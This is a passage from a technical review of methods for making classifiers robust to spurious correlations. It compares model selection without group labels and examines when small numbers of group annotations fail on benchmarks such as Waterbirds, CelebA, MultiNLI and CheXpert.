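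This makes the length of the first stage less important. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy without the adjustments fell from 82.2% to 68.9% as the first stage grew from 80 to 120 epochs. With λ = 70, it stayed between 88.5% and 88.8%. A method with such stable results needs less precise tuning and therefore fewer annotations.

The next table compares the two selection criteria for both methods, giving worst-group accuracy from Li and colleagues' own runs.

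| Dataset | Just Train Twice, group labels | Just Train Twice, ClassDiff | BAM, group labels | BAM, ClassDiff |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Waterbirds | 86.8% | 87.1% | 89.2% | 89.1% |
| CelebA | 78.7% | 75.4% | 83.5% | 80.1% |
| MultiNLI | 68.1% | 66.5% | 71.2% | 70.8% |
| CivilComments | 77.7% | 77.7% | 79.3% | 79.3% |

Selecting models with ClassDiff instead of group labels lowered worst-group accuracy by about 3 points on CelebA and at most 1.6 on the other datasets. Selecting by average accuracy had lowered Just Train Twice's worst-group accuracy on CelebA by about 40 points. The comparison slightly favours ClassDiff, because Li and colleagues took some settings, such as the learning rate, from earlier work that had tuned them with group labels.

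They prove that ClassDiff is small whenever all groups have similar accuracy, but a small ClassDiff does not guarantee similar group accuracies. On the Waterbirds validation set, a classifier that used only the background would get half of the landbirds and half of the waterbirds right. Its ClassDiff and worst-group accuracy would both be almost zero. The criterion can therefore detect a failure only if it lowers one class's accuracy more than the other's.

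CelebA has the first kind of failure, though blond men have little direct effect on its ClassDiff. They are only 6% of blond people, so raising their accuracy from 47% to 100% would add about 3 points to the accuracy of the blond class. ClassDiff probably works on CelebA mainly because changes that help blond women also help blond men.

### Choosing by inferred environments

Ghaznavi, Asadollahzadeh and colleagues (2024), in *Trained Models Tell Us How to Make Them Robust to Spurious Correlation*, replace the groups with parts of the validation set that a program finds. Their method, EVaLS, starts from a network trained in the standard way:

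1. Split the validation set at random into two halves.
2. In the first half, take the *k* examples with the highest loss and the *k* with the lowest loss from each class, and retrain the last layer on them.
3. Divide the second half into two "environments" in which the relation between the network's predictions and the class differs strongly, then split each environment by class.
4. Repeat step 2 with other values of *k* and other settings, and keep the model with the highest accuracy on its worst environment.

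High-loss examples come disproportionately from minority groups and low-loss examples from majority groups, so a suitable *k* gives a roughly balanced reweighting set. The environments are useful for choosing *k* if one of them contains a larger share of the minority group than the other. Ghaznavi and colleagues call the difference between these shares the group shift. If accuracy within each group is the same in both environments, then for each class

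$$\text{accuracy gap between environments}=\text{group shift}\times\text{accuracy gap between groups}$$

On the datasets with spurious correlations, the average group shift was 28.7 points. At that shift, a 45-point gap between majority and minority groups would appear as a gap of about 13 points between environments. In the minority class of CivilComments, the shift was only 0.8 points, which would reduce the same gap to 0.4 points, too small to guide a choice. The shift was also below 2 points in two of MultiNLI's three classes. Ghaznavi and colleagues do not apply EVaLS to CivilComments or MultiNLI.

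Where the method does apply, inferred environments worked about as well as true groups for model selection:

| Dataset | Selected by true groups | Selected by inferred environments |
|---|---:|---:|
| Waterbirds | 89.4% ± 0.3 | 88.4% ± 3.1 |
| CelebA | 84.6% ± 1.6 | 85.3% ± 0.4 |
| UrbanCars | 83.5% ± 1.7 | 82.1% ± 0.9 |

The differences are at most 1.4 points, and the CelebA difference corresponds to about one blond man. But with inferred environments, results on Waterbirds varied much more between runs, which is a drawback for a developer who can't check worst-group accuracy before using the model.

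Selecting by group labels can even work worse than selecting by inferred environments if the labels record only one of several spurious attributes. Ghaznavi and colleagues built images with two spurious attributes, the style and the colour of a small picture below the main object, and supplied labels only for the style. EVaLS was more accurate on the worst combination of style and colour when it selected by inferred environments than when it selected by the labelled style groups.

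### Recent tests of selection without group labels

Recent evidence for model selection without group labels is limited. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* includes a test of POTER without group labels for training or selection. The test uses the whole Waterbirds validation set as the reference and selects models by average validation accuracy.

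The paper concludes that POTER can do well this way if the validation data are representative of the test data, which is a strong condition. The Waterbirds validation set is balanced within each class, so average accuracy reflects how well a model handles minority groups. In CelebA's validation set, blond men account for less than 1% of the average, so average accuracy barely depends on how well a model classifies them.

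Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation, one of the methods in Delzer and Bender's 2026 comparison, uses a different selection criterion. It alters each image just enough to change the network's answer, then asks a teacher whether the image now really belongs to the other class. If the network relies on a watermark, for example, the alteration may change only the watermark, and the teacher will say no. Delzer and Bender stopped training when the teacher agreed with the network most often. In six of nine experiments, the method had higher average accuracy over the groups than each of four methods that used true group labels.

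The comparison doesn't separate the effect of the selection criterion from the effect of the method, which also trains on the altered images. The method also still needs human work. The teacher had to judge four altered versions of each of 1,000 images, about 4,000 judgements in total. In the experiments the teacher was a second network trained on group-balanced data, but in practice it would be a person.

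## When do a few annotations fail?

A few annotations can be enough when the network has learned the core feature, most annotations in the rarest group are correct, and someone has identified every attribute the classifier exploits. The standard benchmarks mostly meet these conditions. When a condition isn't met, more annotations of the same kind often don't help.

### Features the network never learned

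Deep feature reweighting changes the weights of the last layer but not the features it receives. If φ stands for those features and *m* for the number of annotations, the worst-group error has two parts:

$$\text{error}(m)=\underbrace{e^{*}(\phi)}_{\text{best possible last layer}}+\underbrace{r(m)}_{\text{cost of having few examples}}$$

Only *r*(*m*) shrinks as *m* grows. If a network gives waterbirds and landbirds nearly the same features, no last layer can separate them, even if every image is annotated.

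Much of what the last layer needs usually comes from pretraining on ImageNet, a large collection of general photographs. Kirichenko and colleagues measured this contribution by leaving out either the pretraining or the later training on the dataset itself. The table gives worst-group accuracy, using the same validation annotations in every case.

| How the network learned its features | Waterbirds, standard training | Waterbirds, last layer refitted | CelebA, standard training | CelebA, last layer refitted |
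|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| ImageNet, then the dataset | 74.9% | 92.9% | 46.9% | 88.3% |
| The dataset only | 6.9% | 53.9% | 39.8% | 85.0% |
| ImageNet only | – | 88.7% | – | 73.1% |

Without pretraining, the refitted layer did little better than guessing on the worst group of Waterbirds, but it lost only 3 points on CelebA. Kirichenko and colleagues attribute the difference to Waterbirds' much smaller training set, which has too few images to learn useful features from scratch.

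A very strong spurious correlation can also keep a network from learning the core feature well. In ColorMNIST, handwritten digits fall into five classes, and each class has a usual colour. Kirichenko and colleagues varied how often the training digits had their class's usual colour, then refitted the last layer on digits with random colours.

| Training digits in the usual colour | Standard training | Last layer refitted |
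|---:|---:|---:|
| 80% | 85.1% | 93.8% |
| 90% | 66.0% | 92.6% |
| 95% | 40.8% | 91.6% |
| 99.5% | 0.0% | 80.4% |
| 100% | 0.0% | 77.3% |

A network trained without the correlation reached 94.5% accuracy. Refitting recovered nearly all of that accuracy when the correlation was 95% or lower. At higher correlations, accuracy fell by up to 14 points even though the reweighting data were just as balanced, so the loss must come from the features.

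Even a very large reweighting set may not make up for weak features. When an object's shape and texture suggest different classes, a standard ImageNet network follows the shape in 21.4% of cases. Kirichenko and colleagues raised this to 34.0% by refitting the last layer on about 1.2 million images with altered textures. A network with every layer trained on such images reached 81.4%.

A more recent experiment confirms that pretraining matters. Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, trained a network from scratch to tell cats from dogs in images with four artificial spurious attributes, such as a coloured border. Refitting the last layer on edited images that broke all four correlations gave a worst-group accuracy of 19.0%, while training the whole network on edited images gave 71.3%. With a pretrained network on bird photographs, the two methods gave 95.7% and 98.2%, respectively.

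A developer can look for this problem by refitting the last layer with half the annotations. If accuracy barely changes, the money is better spent on a different pretrained network or more training data than on further annotations.

### Groups with no examples to annotate

Sometimes the dataset has no examples of the minority group to annotate. None of the 2,513 malignant images that Le and colleagues collected showed a coloured patch. With 95% confidence, the share of malignant images with a patch is below about 3/2,513, or 0.12%, so finding 60 of them would probably take more than 50,000 malignant images.

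The patches that Le and colleagues pasted onto images may have created a new spurious attribute. After they refitted the last layer, accuracy was higher with a patch than without, by 13 points on malignant images and 18 points on benign ones. A patch should not make a lesion easier to diagnose. One explanation is that the classifier learned to tell pasted patches from original ones.

Edits can also change the class by mistake. Alavi added a watermark to a version of Waterbirds and trained on images with swapped backgrounds. Worst-group accuracy fell from 93.4% to 63.4% when 5% of the edits replaced the bird with one of the other class but kept the old label.

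With several attributes, the rarest combination may be missing from the data. In the images of cats and dogs, each of the four attributes agreed with the class 95% of the time, so all four conflict with it in about one image in 160,000, and the training set had only 8,000 images. Deep feature reweighting with group labels reached only 43.6% on this dataset.

### Wrong group annotations

Annotators' mistakes can put many mislabeled examples in a rare group, just as wrong pseudo-labels can. CelebA's validation set has 2,874 blond women and 182 blond men. If annotators record the wrong gender 5% of the time, about 144 women enter the "blond men" group and 9 men leave it, so the group contains 173 men and 144 women. Balancing the four recorded groups then makes actual blond men only about 14% of the reweighting set, instead of the intended 25%.

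In general, let *q* be the group's share of its class and *p* the error rate. The fraction of the recorded group that really belongs to it is

$$\frac{(1-p)\,q}{(1-p)\,q+p\,(1-q)}$$

This is one half when *p* equals *q*. Annotations with a 5% error rate can therefore be good enough for one dataset and nearly useless for another.

*Robustness to Subpopulation Shift with Domain Label Noise* (Stromberg, Ayyagari and colleagues, 2024) proves a related result for an idealised last layer with unlimited data. It assumes that all groups have the same symmetric spread around their centres and that the classes are equal in size. Discarding majority examples then gives the same worst-group accuracy as weighting minority examples more heavily. This accuracy falls steadily as the annotations' error rate rises. At an error rate of 50%, where the annotations carry no information, it equals that of standard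 training.

Their experiments follow the same pattern. The table gives the worst-group accuracy of a last layer refitted on group-balanced data at different error rates. The first column of figures shows the result of applying the formula above to the rarest group in each validation set, and the last column shows the accuracy of a method that retrains without group annotations.

| Dataset | Correct members at 5% errors | No errors | 5% errors | 10% errors | 20% errors | RAD |
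|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Waterbirds | 95% | 92.1% | 91.7% | 92.1% | 92.4% | 92.5% |
| CivilComments | 93% | 80.7% | 80.4% | 81.1% | 81.3% | 81.6% |
| CelebA | 55% | 86.1% | 84.1% | 83.0% | 78.8% | 83.5% |
| MultiNLI | 30% | 73.2% | 68.0% | 65.9% | 65.3% | 68.5% |

Annotation errors made no difference on the two datasets where the groups within each class are similar in size. On MultiNLI, a 10% error rate removed almost all the benefit of group annotations, leaving the result close to the 65.4% obtained by refitting the last layer without balancing.

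The size of the loss on CelebA is less certain. In a second set of runs, Stromberg and colleagues averaged ten balanced fits, as deep feature reweighting does. Accuracy fell from 87.3% to 79.2% at an error rate of 10%, a much larger drop than in the table. Averaging reduces the variation from random sampling, but all ten fits use the same wrong annotations.

The method in the last column, Regularized Annotation of Domains (RAD), first fits a last layer to the unbalanced data with a very strong L1 penalty. The few features that keep nonzero weights tend to be the spurious ones, so the examples this layer gets wrong come largely from minority groups. RAD then fits a new last layer that gives those examples more weight. When the first step used an L2 penalty, which shrinks weights without setting them to zero, accuracy on CelebA was 68.4%, compared with 83.5% for L1.

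Stromberg and colleagues conclude that RAD beats annotation-based methods once 5% of the annotations are wrong. On CelebA that is true for weighting the groups (82.6%) but not for discarding examples (84.1%). The researchers also chose RAD's settings using correct group annotations for half of the validation set, which is about 9,900 images on CelebA. A developer with that many correct annotations could refit the last layer on them instead.

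Checking the rare group a second time may be cheaper. In the CelebA example, a second annotator would check the 317 images recorded as blond men. If this annotator had the same error rate and made mistakes independently of the first, about 164 men and 7 women would remain in the group. Annotators tend to mislabel the same difficult images, so the second check would remove fewer errors in practice.

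### Wrong class labels

A wrong class label causes a different problem by making a correct prediction look like a mistake. Suppose a network is right about 95% of 1,000 images, and 10% of the class labels are wrong. The network makes 45 real mistakes on the 900 correctly labeled images, and 95 of its correct predictions on the other 100 look like mistakes. A method that looks for minority examples among the mistakes would find mostly mislabeled images.

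Stromberg, Ayyagari and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Label Noise Robustness for Domain-Agnostic Fair Corrections via Nearest Neighbors Label Spreading* by flipping class labels in the data for the last layer. They compared RAD with group balancing based on the true spurious attribute.

| Wrong class labels | CelebA, balanced groups | CelebA, RAD | CelebA, RAD with correction | Waterbirds, balanced groups | Waterbirds, RAD | Waterbirds, RAD with correction |
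|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0% | 85.7% | 83.9% | 83.9% | 92.3% | 91.2% | 90.9% |
| 10% | 84.6% | 81.8% | 83.2% | 89.5% | 79.3% | 90.7% |
| 20% | 84.1% | 0.0% | 82.3% | 86.9% | 50.7% | 89.9% |
| 30% | 83.1% | 0.0% | 79.5% | 78.1% | 19.5% | 86.9% |

RAD tolerates wrong group annotations because it does not retrain on them, but it can collapse when class labels are wrong. Group balancing shows nearly the opposite pattern on CelebA, where having 30% of class labels wrong reduces performance by less than 3 points.

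The correction relabels each example with the most common class among its nearest neighbours in the network's feature space. It works because a trained network places images of the same class close together, so a mislabelled image usually has correctly labelled neighbours. Stromberg and colleagues do not expect this to work as well for group annotations, since standard training does not cluster images by background in the same way. Their network had also learned its features from correct labels, which a developer with noisy data may not have.

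Group annotations give less protection when the whole network trains on wrong class labels. *Improving Group Robustness Under Noisy Labels Using Predictive Uncertainty* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2022) tested this with Spread Spurious Attribute, which trains its final classifier with Group DRO. The method's worst-group accuracy on CelebA fell from 89.9% to 73.5% when 10% of the class labels were wrong, and to 63.2% when 30% were wrong.

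The group sizes may explain why. If 10% of the class labels are wrong, the training group labelled as blond men contains about 6,700 non-blond men and 1,250 blond men. Its loss stays high because most of its labels are wrong, so Group DRO keeps raising its weight. Fixed equal group weights are safer because they give the non-blond men labelled as blond less total weight than those labelled correctly, so the last layer can still learn to classify non-blond men correctly.

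Oh and colleagues propose choosing the examples on which a network is most uncertain, instead of those it gets wrong. Their method kept 77.8% worst-group accuracy on CelebA when 30% of the class labels were wrong. But it reached only 82.6% with correct labels, so it makes sense mainly for a developer who already suspects that many labels are wrong.

### Attributes that nobody annotated

Group annotations record only the attributes someone thought to annotate. If the classifier also relies on an unannotated attribute, correcting its reliance on the annotated one can make it do worse on examples where the unannotated attribute conflicts with the class. Researchers call this the Whac-a-Mole effect.

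Alavi explains it with a simple linear model in which the core feature and each spurious attribute vote for a class. Let *s* be the strength of each vote. An example whose core feature points to the right class gets the correct answer only if

$$s_{\text{core}}+\sum_{\text{agree}}s_j-\sum_{\text{conflict}}s_j>0$$

where the sums run over the spurious attributes that training has not yet corrected. Suppose the bird has strength 1, the background 2 and a watermark 1.5. If only the watermark conflicts with the class, the total is 1 + 2 − 1.5 = 1.5, and the answer is right. After training removes the influence of the background, the total is 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, and the answer is wrong. The background had been hiding the classifier's reliance on the watermark.

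In the same model, correcting another attribute never lowers accuracy on the worst combination. When both attributes conflict with the class, the total rises from −2.5 to −0.5, which is closer to a right answer but still wrong.

Both effects appeared on the Waterbirds images with watermarks. Correcting the background lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% on images where only the watermark conflicted with the class. Correcting the watermark lowered accuracy from 91.9% to 86.2% on images where only the background conflicted with the class. But worst-group accuracy over all combinations rose from 66.5% to 93.4% when training corrected the background, to 85.8% when it corrected the watermark, and to 98.2% when it corrected both. On average, the changes were in the same directions for CLIP, whether Alavi fine-tuned it or fitted only a linear classifier on its features.

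The losses can be much larger when there are more attributes. In the images of cats and dogs, which had eight attributes, correcting four of them lowered accuracy by 42 points on the groups where only the other four conflicted with the class.

These experiments edited images instead of balancing annotated groups, but a method tuned with group labels had the same effect. On UrbanCars, where both the background and a second object correlate with the type of car, Just Train Twice closed the accuracy gap due to the background but widened the gap due to the object to 16.4 points. How several attributes interact in larger models is less clear. *MiMu* (2025), which presents a method for transformers, suggests that adding a weak spurious attribute can reduce a model's reliance on a strong one, but leaves the interaction to future work.

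A developer who annotated only backgrounds would probably miss the damage. If the watermark conflicts with the class in 10% of a group's images, a loss of 3.8 points on those images lowers the group's accuracy by less than 0.4 points, which is well below the uncertainty of most test sets.

Annotating both attributes works much better. With group labels, deep feature reweighting reached 86.9% on UrbanCars, where standard training reached 20.0%, and 89.6% on Waterbirds with watermarks. But the number of annotations needed grows quickly. In the watermarked training set, 5% of backgrounds and 10% of watermarks conflict with the class, so both conflict in about one image in 200.

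No method can identify an unnamed spurious attribute from the training data alone, because two explanations of which feature causes the class can fit the same data equally well. Alavi's program therefore uses existing vision-language and language models to compare images the classifier gets wrong with ones it confidently gets right, and to propose attributes that might explain the difference. It then edits each attribute and measures how much the classifier's output changes. The program named both attributes on UrbanCars and on the watermarked Waterbirds images, though in one run it found the watermark only after correcting the background. A search for hidden attributes should therefore continue after the first correction.

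Finding an attribute is easier than correcting for it automatically. When the program had to generate its own edits, worst-group accuracy on CelebA was 42.8%, slightly below the 44.8% of standard training. Alavi also trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another and tested them on HANS, a dataset designed to expose shortcuts. Using all twelve kinds of rewriting gave 64.7% accuracy, more than the 62.8% from the program's selection or the 59.0% from standard training.

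### How well do the benchmarks represent practice?

Each of the four main benchmarks, at least in its usual form, has a single known attribute, and the networks start from large pretrained models. A few annotations may look sufficient because researchers have tested them where they are most likely to work.

Results elsewhere partly support this objection. Bell and colleagues point out that deep feature reweighting ranked first on Waterbirds but second to last on NICO++, a set of objects photographed in different settings, in results from an earlier comparison. To find out why benchmarks disagree, they calculate

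$$K=\log\frac{P(\text{worst-group labels}\mid\text{model trained with groups reweighted})}{P(\text{worst-group labels}\mid\text{model from standard training})}$$

A high *K* means that giving the groups equal influence helps, so the spurious correlation is a major source of difficulty. *K* is 2.39 for CelebA, 1.32 for Waterbirds and 1.00 for CivilComments, but −0.15 for MultiNLI and −0.47 for NICO++. Spurious correlation does not seem to be the main problem in NICO++, so the poor ranking there is weak evidence against small annotation budgets. It does show that group annotations can be the wrong thing to collect when a group does badly for another reason.

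By the same measure, CelebA is the most informative of the four benchmarks. It consists of real photographs, its validation set is as skewed as its training set, and the spurious correlation accounts for much of the difficulty. MultiNLI is the least informative, and its results are also poor predictors of results on similar benchmarks.

Medical images are a harder test. CheXpert, a set of chest X-rays, has a *K* of 1.35, almost the same as Waterbirds. Yet when Bell and colleagues compared 22 methods, the highest worst-group accuracy was 75.1% on CheXpert and 87.0% on Waterbirds. The best method on CheXpert used a loss that balances the classes and needs no group annotations for training, although the researchers used group annotations to select its settings.

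Deep feature reweighting also improved worst-group accuracy in the chest X-ray experiments of Ghosh and colleagues and of Qiu and colleagues, but it left far more errors than it does on birds or hair colour. This may be partly because signs of disease are harder to recognise than a bird. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) notes that models tend to rely on spurious features when the relevant ones are noisier. Group annotations can reduce that reliance, but they do not make the signs of disease clearer.
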